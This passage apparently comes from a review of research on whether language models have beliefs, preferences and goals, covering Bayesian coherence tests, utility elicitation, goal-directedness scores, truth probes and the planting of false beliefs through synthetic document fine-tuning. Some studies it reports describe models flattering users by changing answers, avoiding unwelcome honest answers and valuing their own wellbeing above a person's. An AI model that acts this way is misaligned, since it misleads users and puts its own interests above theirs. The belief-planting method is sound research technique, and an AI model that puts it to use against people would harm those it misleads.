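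Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. They measured how far each deviated from a Bayesian update, a quantity called the "information processing gap". Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow rules of thumb that the model had learned. These rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

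Chen and colleagues infer that the models' assumptions about probabilities were wrong. In the example above, a positive test might be only three times as likely in someone with the disease, which would make the right answer 25%. A model that calculated correctly from its own figure would say 50%, while one that went straight to 25% would be right but would contradict its own figure. An auditor who wants to know what the second model believes should probably look at the 25%, since the model would act on that number. Its statement about the test seems more like a poor account of its reasoning.

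How coherent models appear also depends on the measure. An early draft of *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* (2025) reported that larger and more capable models were less consistent with the theorem. The later version replaced its measure of error with a coefficient and reported that they were more consistent. Models almost never meet a nearly exact standard. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested probabilities estimated from models' internal activations against four conditions of coherence, allowing almost no margin for error. For each model and subject, at most 0.206% of cases met all four.

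None of this contradicts Smolin and Wilder, because they ask about only one unknown in each case. A model could have a credence of 0.6 that a bill will pass and 0.5 that it will fail, act on each credence in every bet, and score perfectly on both questions, even though the credences add up to more than 1. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found both patterns in the same models. Their stated beliefs agreed well with their choices of which experiments to run, but they overreacted to the first results, which largely overwrote their earlier beliefs.

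Together, the results give more support for attributing particular beliefs to capable models than for attributing a complete and coherent set. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out that Davidson and Lewis both made coherence a precondition for having any beliefs. If a model gave very different credences to two sentences with almost the same meaning, we could not say what it believed. But people also break the rules of probability, and we still attribute beliefs to them. A reasonable compromise is to require coherence only among the claims that a particular finding depends on.

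*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the more basic questions of why we should expect coherence from systems trained on incoherent text and whether it makes sense to speak of how strongly a model believes something. Smolin and Wilder's method partly answers the second question by defining strength of belief as the number that best predicts a model's answers and choices. That answer applies only to models in which one number predicts them well.

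### What an explanation without beliefs would have to predict

A critic who thinks models have no beliefs needs another explanation of why a model's answers agree. The model might have a separate habit for each kind of question. The answers would still be correlated, because all the prompts contain the same patient record and any accurate habit would depend on the same warning signs. But separate habits should produce different mistakes, so each decision should contain information about the patient that the other answers lack. Smolin and Wilder looked for this extra information and found that, for highly capable models, it averaged less than 5% of the condition's prevalence. There would also be no reason for separate habits to follow the same rule, so a rule fitted to two framings should fail on the third.

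The answers might instead depend on a single cue. If a model judged patients only by their age, one number would predict its answers to the kidney questions very well, but it would be odd to call that number a belief about kidney disease. Adding diabetes to a patient's record would not change such a model's answers. Smolin and Wilder compare different patients and don't change one fact at a time, so their results don't rule out this explanation for any one domain. An auditor could test it by adding a single piece of evidence to a record. If the model has a belief about the disease, its stated probability, bets and screening decisions should all shift in the same direction.

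The prompts told the models to reason in writing before answering, which makes their answers harder to interpret. A model might calculate a probability each time and compare it with the instructed threshold. Its answers would then agree because it had repeated the calculation, even if it had stored no opinion about the patient beforehand. Interpretationists can still call the estimate a belief, since it predicts what the model does. Representationalists would want to know whether any state of the model carries the estimate before the writing starts. Smolin and Wilder found that answers usually predicted one another better when they followed the same stretch of reasoning, so some of what they measure probably forms during the reasoning.

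Finally, a model might only be predicting what a person in its position would write. If that person always followed the evidence, this explanation would make the same predictions as belief, and the disagreement would only be about what to call it. The predictions differ when people tend to ignore the evidence. Suppose every player in a game of Werewolf accuses Jamie, but the model has private evidence that Jamie is innocent. If it is imitating a typical player who follows the crowd, it should state a high probability that Jamie is a werewolf and vote against her. If it has a belief based on the evidence, it should state a low probability, refuse a bet on her guilt at ordinary odds, and vote against someone else.

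## Testing for stable preferences and goals

Researchers can check a model's belief that a patient has kidney disease against the patient's blood tests. They can't check a desire this way, because no fact about the world makes it correct or incorrect to prefer poetry to arithmetic. Prompts also make a model's own desires hard to identify, because models usually do what their prompts ask. A model that avoids missed cases when the prompt penalises them, as in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, may show no concern for them under a different prompt. An auditor mostly wants to know which concerns remain when the prompt changes, since a developer can't remove those by rewriting the instructions.

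### Three accounts of desire

A dispositional account such as Stalnaker's defines desire by what a system tends to bring about, given its beliefs, so researchers can easily apply it to a language model. The account is also undemanding, because a model that obeys every instruction would count as desiring whatever its user last asked for.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) follow the philosopher Timothy Schroeder in using a broader set of signs of desire, namely its typical effects on how someone acts, feels and thinks. A woman who wants to visit her sister looks up trains, is pleased to find a cheap ticket, is disappointed when the line closes, and is quick to notice news about her sister's town. Some of these signs have counterparts in a language model. A researcher can check whether the model pursues an outcome in several ways, returns to the subject without prompting and describes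 the outcome as good.

On other views, to want something is at least partly to be disposed to feel pleased at getting it or displeased at missing it, so a model that can't feel pleasure has no desires, however it behaves. Cappelen and Dever think we already have good evidence that models have desires, so they conclude that if desire requires pleasure, models have pleasures too. Some people will object that pleasure is a sensation. Cappelen and Dever reply that a professor can take great pleasure in her students' enthusiasm for the reading, and this pleasure doesn't seem to be a sensation.

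The example of the professor shows that pleasure need not be like the taste of chocolate, but a critic can say that her pleasure depends on her being conscious. The reversal will persuade only people who already accept the evidence for desires. Behavioural tests can't settle the question for anyone who thinks desire requires felt pleasure, so they are mainly relevant to the other two accounts.

### Four explanations of the same behaviour

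Suppose a travel assistant recommends trains over flights whenever a customer could take either. It might have a lasting goal of cutting emissions. It might instead be following an instruction to cut emissions, repeating a habit of recommending trains that it picked up in training, or playing an environmental campaigner. These explanations predict the same recommendations until something changes. Each column of the table describes a case in which one thing changes and the rest stays the same.

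| Explanation | The prompt stops mentioning emissions | Trains start to pollute more than flights | The model gets a different role to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting goal | Still recommends trains | Switches to flights | Still recommends trains |
| Instruction | Stops favouring trains | Switches to flights | Still recommends trains |
| Habit | Still recommends trains | Still recommends trains | Still recommends trains |
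| Acted part | Still recommends trains | Switches to flights | Stops favouring trains |

Psychologists separate goals from habits in much the same way. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) explains that people acting on a goal choose actions for their outcomes, whereas habits are relatively insensitive to what the outcomes are worth. The third column is therefore the best test for a habit. Real behaviour may well be a mixture of goals and habits. A model's ordinary helpful manner may also be a role it is playing, so whether the goal belongs to the model or the character is a separate question.

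### Inferring utilities from choices

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, and researchers can do the same with a model by offering it two options at a time. They might ask it to choose between writing a poem and fixing a bug, then between fixing a bug and sorting a list. A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so they repeat each question and record how often the model picks each option.

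| Choice | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Poem over bug | 67% | 70% |
| Bug over list | 75% | 70% |
| Poem over list | 86% | 30% |

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method, gives each option a strength and sets the odds of choosing one option over another equal to the ratio of their strengths. Strengths of 6 for the poem, 3 for the bug and 1 for the list fit the first language model's choices exactly. The odds are 6 to 3 for the poem over the bug (67%), 3 to 1 for the bug over the list (75%) and 6 to 1 for the poem over the list (86%). An option's utility is the logarithm of its strength.

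The second model usually prefers the poem to the bug, the bug to the list and the list to the poem. No strengths fit these choices, because the poem would need a higher strength than the list and also a lower one. The method's best fit gives all three options the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair. If the model were willing to pay a little for each swap to an option it preferred, someone could charge it for three swaps, return it to the option it started with, and repeat the process.

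Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a similar method on 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with standard deviation σ, which gives:

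P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. If the two averages are equal, the formula gives 50%.

More capable models' choices fitted the formula better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, whereas coin tosses would produce cycles in 25%. The utilities also helped predict answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the rankings stayed similar across seven languages, and when the prompt had different labels for the options, typing errors, or long stretches of unrelated software text before the question.

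These results are good evidence that capable models' answers don't depend on how a question happens to be worded. They are weaker evidence of desire, because answers that follow any single scale will be consistent. A model that ranked cities by population, for example, would also produce almost no cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked a model to answer as various politicians and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. A role the model plays can therefore have a distinctive preference ranking too. To find out whether a ranking depends on the role, researchers would have to assign several roles that give no reason to change it, such as an accountant, a nurse and a history teacher, and check which preferences stay the same.

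### Whether one human life counts for more than another

In the study's best-known result, Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated such exchange rates by fitting the utility of saving N lives in each country with a curve of the form a ln N + b. For example, if a is 2 for both countries, and b is 0 for the United States and 4.6 for Japan, saving one Japanese life has a utility of 4.6, and so does saving ten American lives, since 2 × ln 10 is about 4.6. They also found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

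In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the forced choice had created this ranking. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of the 11 countries on two scales, three times in each direction. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

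Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they gave five models 180 questions from opinion surveys and reversed the order of the possible answers. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human survey. In another test, models compared versions of a cover letter that expressed different cultural values. Their preferences on some of these values changed when the prompt called them a career coach instead of a hiring manager, or asked for reasons before a rating. Khan and colleagues conclude that many expressed preferences result from how researchers ask about them.

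The neutral answers don't fully explain the ranking. An indifferent model could have answered "A" whichever order the options came in, and *Utility Engineering* treats that pattern as indifference because averaging over both orders gives 50%. Something about the countries must have affected GPT-4o's forced choices. But it might only have broken ties, as when a shopper who doesn't care which of two tins of soup she buys always takes the red one. The neutral answers might equally be a habit, if training taught the model to say that all lives are equal.

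GPT-4o's supposed exchange rate between American and Japanese lives could reflect a lasting preference or just a tie-breaker, used only when the options otherwise seem equal. A better test would be to ask GPT-4o to choose between saving ten American lives and one Japanese life, with a neutral option available. A tie-breaker shouldn't outweigh nine extra lives. Researchers could then have the model distribute medical supplies in a simulated emergency, without asking about the value of lives. If it sent fewer supplies to Americans under several different descriptions of its job, a lasting preference would be a better explanation than a tie-breaker.

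Utilities of some kind are easy to find in a language model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that when a model must state its choice in a single token, the rule it uses to pick the token is exactly a standard economic model of random choice. The network gives each token a score, and the odds of "A" over "B" depend only on the difference between their scores, so the scores already behave like utilities. This is true even when the question has nothing to do with preferences, such as which letter comes next in the alphabet. A test for stable preferences therefore has to show that the same utilities explain choices from different menus. The choices of the models they tested were highly transitive, meaning that they rarely formed cycles, but estimates of the models' attitudes to risk differed by nearly a factor of four between model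 families. It is not yet known whether a model's attitude to risk stays the same when it can reason at length.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using such results to diagnose how a trained system behaves rather than as evidence of a stable utility function, because they vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject.

### Choices that the model has to carry out

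Most of these experiments test preferences about outcomes that the model will never bring about. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The prompt didn't specify which task to choose, so simple obedience can't explain the pattern of choices.

In one experiment, models chose between two versions of a task, one with twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. The models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, even after allowing for the length of the output, and this effect was larger in more capable models. A general preference for short answers would not explain the difference between tedious and creative tasks.

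In another experiment, models chose between questions from the website Quora and questions that would elicit the kind of text they had written when free to write anything. Nearly all preferred the second kind, which Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. A model's favourite and least favourite types of question were typically more than 600 points apart on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. A 600-point gap means the model would choose the favourite about 97% of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers the user wouldn't welcome. The estimated effect was 310 points, or odds of about 6 to 1 against choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one.

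More capable models had fewer cycles here too. The trend was less certain for a third set of tasks, taken from real occupations. Several weak models strongly favoured either the first or the second position, whichever task was in it, and when Wang and colleagues excluded these models, the correlation fell to a level that could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues argue that the choices have real consequences because the model has to do the work. This improves on asking about an imaginary parrot, but the only consequence is that the model writes one text instead of another. A model might choose the leisure questions because they lead to text it produces readily, which would be closer to a habit than a goal. Wang and colleagues also accept that features they didn't label may have driven some of the preferences.

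Changing the tasks could help separate these explanations. If a model wants to avoid tedious work, it should stop avoiding the long list when it has a tool that sorts the words instantly. If it still chooses the short list, it probably has a habit of choosing short lists. If it avoids uncomfortable questions so as not to upset the user, it should answer them more readily when told that only a researcher will read the reply. The leisure preference might be part of a role the model is playing, since AIs in stories often enjoy quiet reflection. Of the 400 essays the models wrote freely, 84% were contemplative in tone. To test whether the preference depends on the role, researchers could repeat the experiment with the model playing a busy newspaper editor.

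People usually make an extra effort to get what they want, so a desire should also work as an incentive. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance on tasks and found no reliable effect. On the cluster account, this is a notable gap. The result matters less on the dispositional account if the models didn't believe they would get the reward or were already doing their best.

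### How hard a model works towards a given goal

Everitt and colleagues study effort directly. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A model that fails because it can't do the task may be fully goal-directed, so they compare its actual performance with how well it could have done if it had used all its relevant abilities:

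GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10%. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall its towers should have been given that ability. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's real towers 16.6 cm and the simulated ones 17.4 cm, the model's goal-directedness is (16.6 − 15)/(17.4 − 15), or about 0.67.

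They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the spring of 2025, on this task and three others that involved planning, building or both. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured the blocks fewer times as part of a larger task than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and the order was mostly the same for how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

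Encouragement made only a moderate difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when a prompt told it to "really go for it", but they were still well below what it could have achieved. Its towers got worse when it was told that its answer didn't matter.

Because the goal always comes from the prompt, a high score shows that the model complies thoroughly, but not whether it has goals of its own. A low score may be more informative because it could reflect a competing preference. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish promptly, which would compete with careful measurement. Researchers could test this by having a program take 20 measurements in response to a single short command. A model that was avoiding long outputs should use the measurements, whereas a model that settled for rough estimates might ignore them.

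*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests an agent by changing its surroundings. The agent performed well in altered environments of equal difficulty and on goals that required an intermediate step. A fixed routine would probably have failed these tests. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected the agent's behaviour, so some of what looks like pursuing a goal may be a reaction to things that resemble one.

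### Games and language agents

Goldstein and Levinstein base part of their tentative case that language models have desires on how models play games. They cite work by Mei and colleagues on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. GPT-3 made more generous offers as the proposer after a turn as the responder. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but it asked for less as the responder after a turn as the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take such adjustments as a sign that models can form plans involving other agents.

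A generous offer in an ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse the split, does not by itself show what a model wants. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that behaviour in such settings also depends on beliefs about the other players. A player who only wants money will offer half if she expects the other player to refuse anything less. Researchers can largely remove this complication with a dictator game, in which the other player has to accept any split. But both games appear in many textbooks, and a model may have learned what people usually offer. A more informative test would describe the same choices as an unfamiliar problem, such as dividing water between two farms, and then change the payoffs so that the usual offer hurts the other side. A model that cares about the other player should change its offer, while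 one repeating a learned pattern would not.

Language agents provide richer evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that agents that write software break a large task into steps, test their code and try something else when a plan fails. An interpretationist can naturally say that such an agent wants to satisfy the user's specification. Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for caution. The user sets the goal, and each session starts without memories of earlier ones. In addition, pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all influence behaviour without forming a clear hierarchy.

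The first of these reasons doesn't rule out desire. A man who organises a party because his sister asked him to can still want it to go well. Whether a goal counts as a desire depends on whether it guides the agent once the agent has it. The written goal did this for the agent that planned a Valentine's Day party. *AI Wellbeing* uses such agents to argue that some AI systems already have beliefs and desires.

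The goal of holding the party lasted longer than one reply because the program stored a written description of it and reused it. If researchers had replaced the party with a chess tournament in that description, the agent would probably have organised a tournament, and the same language model could have run both agents. To test whether the model also contributed a goal, they would have to delete the party from the description and from the agent's stored memories and plans. Otherwise, the agent might keep inviting guests only because its notes recorded that it had started. If the agent then began planning parties again in a new town, with nothing in its notes to suggest one, it would be showing a preference that came from the model's training.

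Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. A model that writes poetry in one conversation and plays chess in the next doesn't seem to have a single aim. They offer two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own desires, or all the conversations might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

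The second reply could explain almost any behaviour unless researchers say in advance what would count against it. For example, they could test the model with users who ask for an honest review of a business plan but obviously hope for praise. A model that mainly wants to please should praise a bad plan, and should do so more often as the user's hopes become clearer. A model that is following instructions should criticise the plan whatever the user hopes. If the model's answers depended mostly on whether the user wrote "review" or "feedback", neither goal would explain them well.

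## Finding and changing beliefs inside a model

When a model praises a bad business plan, its answers may not show whether it thinks the plan is good or is only trying to please the user. Its developer can look for further evidence inside the network by recording the activations while the model reads the plan, and by altering them to see whether the review changes. But she first needs some idea of what would make an internal state count as a belief that the plan is bad.

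### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a model's internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to call it a belief.

A state is accurate if most of the sentences it marks as true are in fact true, on subjects the model ought to know about. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because attributing beliefs to a model is supposed to help explain why it performs so well, and true beliefs explain success. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, as Lewis's version of charity does, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a system could reasonably believe after reading most of the internet. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, so they must leave out sentences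 such as "humans have free will", even though these are often the ones they would most like to ask a model about.

Coherence requires a state that marks "Paris is in France" as true to mark "Paris is not in France" as false. The state should also treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, and cover compound sentences as well as simple ones. Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent state should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1.

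Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work for beliefs about cities, numbers and job candidates. Otherwise researchers could read a model's beliefs only on subjects where they had already worked out how it stores them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth piecemeal and still have beliefs in some sense, so this condition is partly about what is useful to us.

Finally, the model must use the state the way one uses a belief when it works out what to write. The accuracy and use requirements are closely related to the information and use conditions in theories of content.

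None of the conditions is enough by itself. For example, a state that marked whatever most Westerners believe would be accurate on settled facts and fairly coherent. Interpretationists would not require an internal state, but Herrmann and Levinstein think one is worth looking for because a model's insides are much easier to examine than a person's.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a small classifier that tries to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe the usual method. Researchers take simple statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and run each one through the model. At one layer of the network, they record the activations at the final full stop, because by then the network has been able to combine information from the whole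 sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 32 layers, this gives 4,096 numbers for each statement. The researchers subtract the average over all the statements, and an algorithm finds the weights w that best separate true from false in this formula:

p(true) = σ(w · h)

Here h is the list of activations after the subtraction, and w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability. Suppose there were only two activations instead of 4,096, with weights of 2 and −1. A statement with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would have a total of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. One with activations of −1 and 0.4 would have a total of −2.4 and a probability of 0.08. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. They then test the probe on statements it was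 not trained on, giving it only the activations and not the words.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such probe that classified 94% of test statements correctly from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, after some intermediate processing. It concludes that a model that gives a wrong answer may still be able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

But a probe shows only that something in the activations correlates with truth. A model might carry information about truth without using it to decide what to write. The probe might also have picked up another property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as being easy to verify online.

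A powerful probe could even compute part of the answer itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict which answer a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, would give to multiple-choice questions. A probe that could weigh activations from many positions in the text was right 88% of the time. As a control, the same kind of probe was trained on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This helps but doesn't fully rule out the possibility that the probe computed the answers itself, because it would also need correct labels to learn how to do that. A simple linear probe scored only 32%, so researchers who used it alone could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the information was missing.

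An intervention can help show whether a model uses the state a probe has found, which the probe alone can't show. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false and recorded the probability of each answer. They then shifted the activations along the supposed truth direction, towards falsity, and asked again. In the two-number example, subtracting the weights from the first statement's activations changes them to −0.5 and 1.5, and the probe's probability falls from 0.92 to 0.08. If the model becomes much less likely to answer "True", and an equally large shift in a random direction doesn't have this effect, the model is probably using the state.

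The researchers might still have found only a state that controls whether the model says "False". To rule this out, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest altering the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" and asking what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the state affects its advice as a belief would. The test still assumes that the model wants to give good advice. A model that wanted its user to get wet would also rely on a true belief about umbrellas, but altering that belief would change its answer in the opposite way.

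### The early experiments, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues carried out one of the first studies to combine probes and interventions successfully. They trained a small network, of the same general kind as a language model, on written records of games of Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on a board and capturing their opponent's discs. The network received only the names of the squares played, and it learned to predict legal next moves. Probes could read the position of the discs from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different position, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal in that position. The network therefore had an at least approximately accurate representation of the board and used it to predict moves.

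In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a linear probe could also recover the board if it labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", but that it did much worse with the labels "black" and "white". Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take this as a sign that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network. An obvious way of describing a game board turned out to be the wrong one, so we should be cautious about assuming that a network sorts sentences into "true" and "false" rather than, say, "widely believed" and "not widely believed".

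Also in 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". They ran the model on the start of the sentence and saved all its activations. They then ran it again with noise added to the activations for the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gave "Paris" a high probability. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activations at one position in the network. If this brought back the right answer, the restored activations were probably carrying the fact. For many facts, the middle layers at the last token of the subject were especially important. By changing weights in those layers, the researchers could make a model place the tower in Rome.

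Causal tracing gives better evidence than a probe that a model uses a piece of information, because each restored activation is an intervention. But it tests only one association at a time. A model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" and still tell a tourist to take the train to Paris to see it. It would then be odd to say that the model believed the tower was in Rome.

Early truth probes failed on negated sentences. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes were highly accurate on new statements of the same sort. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data contained no negations. When they tested probes on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would score about 50%.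 This happened even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

Another early method used coherence. In 2022 Burns and colleagues looked for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to about 1, without labelling the statements as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also gave unreliable results on rephrased negations. They thought this was because many properties other than truth meet the coherence requirement, such as being true in some other possible world.

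### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now better understand why probes failed on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements about cities. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. By layer 4 the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind, but from layers 4 to 10 they ranked the false statement above the true one in almost every negated pair. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. An early probe may be detecting whether "Paris" and "France" go together. This would give "Paris is in France" a high score, but it would also rank the false "Paris is not in France" above the true "Paris is not in Australia".

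Negation is therefore no longer a decisive objection to truth probes, as long as researchers choose the right layer. The right layer also depends on the kind of statement. To check "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", a model has to count as well as recall facts, and its activations separate true and false statements of this kind only in later layers. The same is true of sums with several steps. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts. They also found that telling the model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the truth direction, and can make it work on more kinds of factual statement. With that instruction, a probe may therefore be partly detecting a judgement the model forms because it was asked to, rather than a belief it would have relied on anyway.

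In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent five kinds of truth in the same way: definitions, ordinary facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55, where chance is 0.5, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. The researchers collected these cases by asking science and maths questions twice, the second time adding that the user was an expert who preferred a particular answer. They count the changed answers as lies, but some may not be, because an expert's opinion is evidence and the model may have changed its belief as well as its answer.

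Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains together, and it did well on each of them. They then steered the model along different directions. Shifting activations along a direction specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but shifting them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. This is a problem for anyone looking for a single state that meets all four conditions, because the direction that best satisfied uniformity did badly on use.

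Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the same four conditions and got more favourable results. Large models did well on accuracy, steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, and training on varied data produced directions that were consistent across domains. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly good for individual attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because steering can reliably change what a model does without improving its answers. A change in behaviour is evidence of belief only if it is the change that a new belief would cause.

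Truth directions may also be unstable over time. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model can represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, while its representations of unrelated general information mostly stay the same. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. This change may be an ordinary change of mind if the user has supplied good evidence, but if the user has only asked for a story, the direction more likely tracks what is true in the current text.

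Most truth probes sort sentences into two groups and reveal little about how strongly a model believes them. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks for something closer to credence. It gave models sequences of symbols from 40 artificial processes, each of which moves at random between hidden states. Anyone who knows the rules can calculate each hidden state's probability from the symbols so far. If two hidden states make the next symbol equally likely and differ only in what tends to come later, a system that tracked only the next symbol would not need to distinguish them. Linear probes recovered more about the hidden states than a next-symbol forecast contains, and the extra amount varied across the 40 processes as theory predicted. This is good evidence that the activations contain accurate probabilities, but a probe can't show that the models act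 on them.

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose a concept such as truth in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a name, such as "flooding" or "hypothetical situations". They can also amplify a feature or switch it off to test whether the model uses it. But most features stand for concepts, and as Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans" showed, researchers can't tell what a system believes or wants just from which concepts are active.

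Internal evidence of intention raises a similar difficulty. Williams analyses how a model writes a rhyming couplet. Researchers found that some features inside the model represent a word it will write at least ten tokens later and help cause the model to write it, much as an intention would. But a rival rhyme can still influence the line, which Williams takes as a reason to doubt that the model is committed to its choice. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan too. For example, a driver who intends to take the motorway may stay in a lane that also leads to the back road. They think researchers would need to see how the feature works in many situations before calling it an intention.

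### Planting a belief

A researcher who shifts activations along a truth direction doesn't know exactly what she has changed. She has more control if she changes what the model learns. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted, and developers train the model under study on them. The researcher chooses the claim, so she knows which belief to look for. If the trained model acts on the claim in tasks unlike the documents, and a copy that wasn't trained on them doesn't, the documents must be responsible. Because the claim is false, she can also separate what the model has learned to treat as true from what is true, widely accepted or easy to verify. In the data for an ordinary truth probe, these properties nearly always coincide. For these reasons, planting a false claim is the strongest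 causal test of belief that researchers have so far.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, training a separate copy for each claim on 40,000 documents about it and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others concerned earlier events, or were technical falsehoods such as "Roman concrete self-heals by absorbing atmospheric methane". The most implausible contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared this training with two other methods. One put the most convincing of 20 prompts in the context window. The other edited the weights directly, using a newer technique than the one Meng and colleagues had used for the Eiffel Tower.

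The researchers measured the depth of each belief in three ways. The first was generality, or whether the model used the belief in related tasks. For the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F), they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on oven maintenance. Both prompts and documents led models to use most of the claims in such tasks, although they worked less well for the most implausible ones. Direct editing failed because it often changed one aspect or consequence of a claim and left the rest alone, so the worry about the tourist and the train to Paris was justified.

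The researchers next measured robustness. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it "actually" believed. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had received the claim in a prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, except for some of the most implausible claims. In a test of six claims planted in another model, Qwen3-32B, allowing more reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, also made almost no difference.

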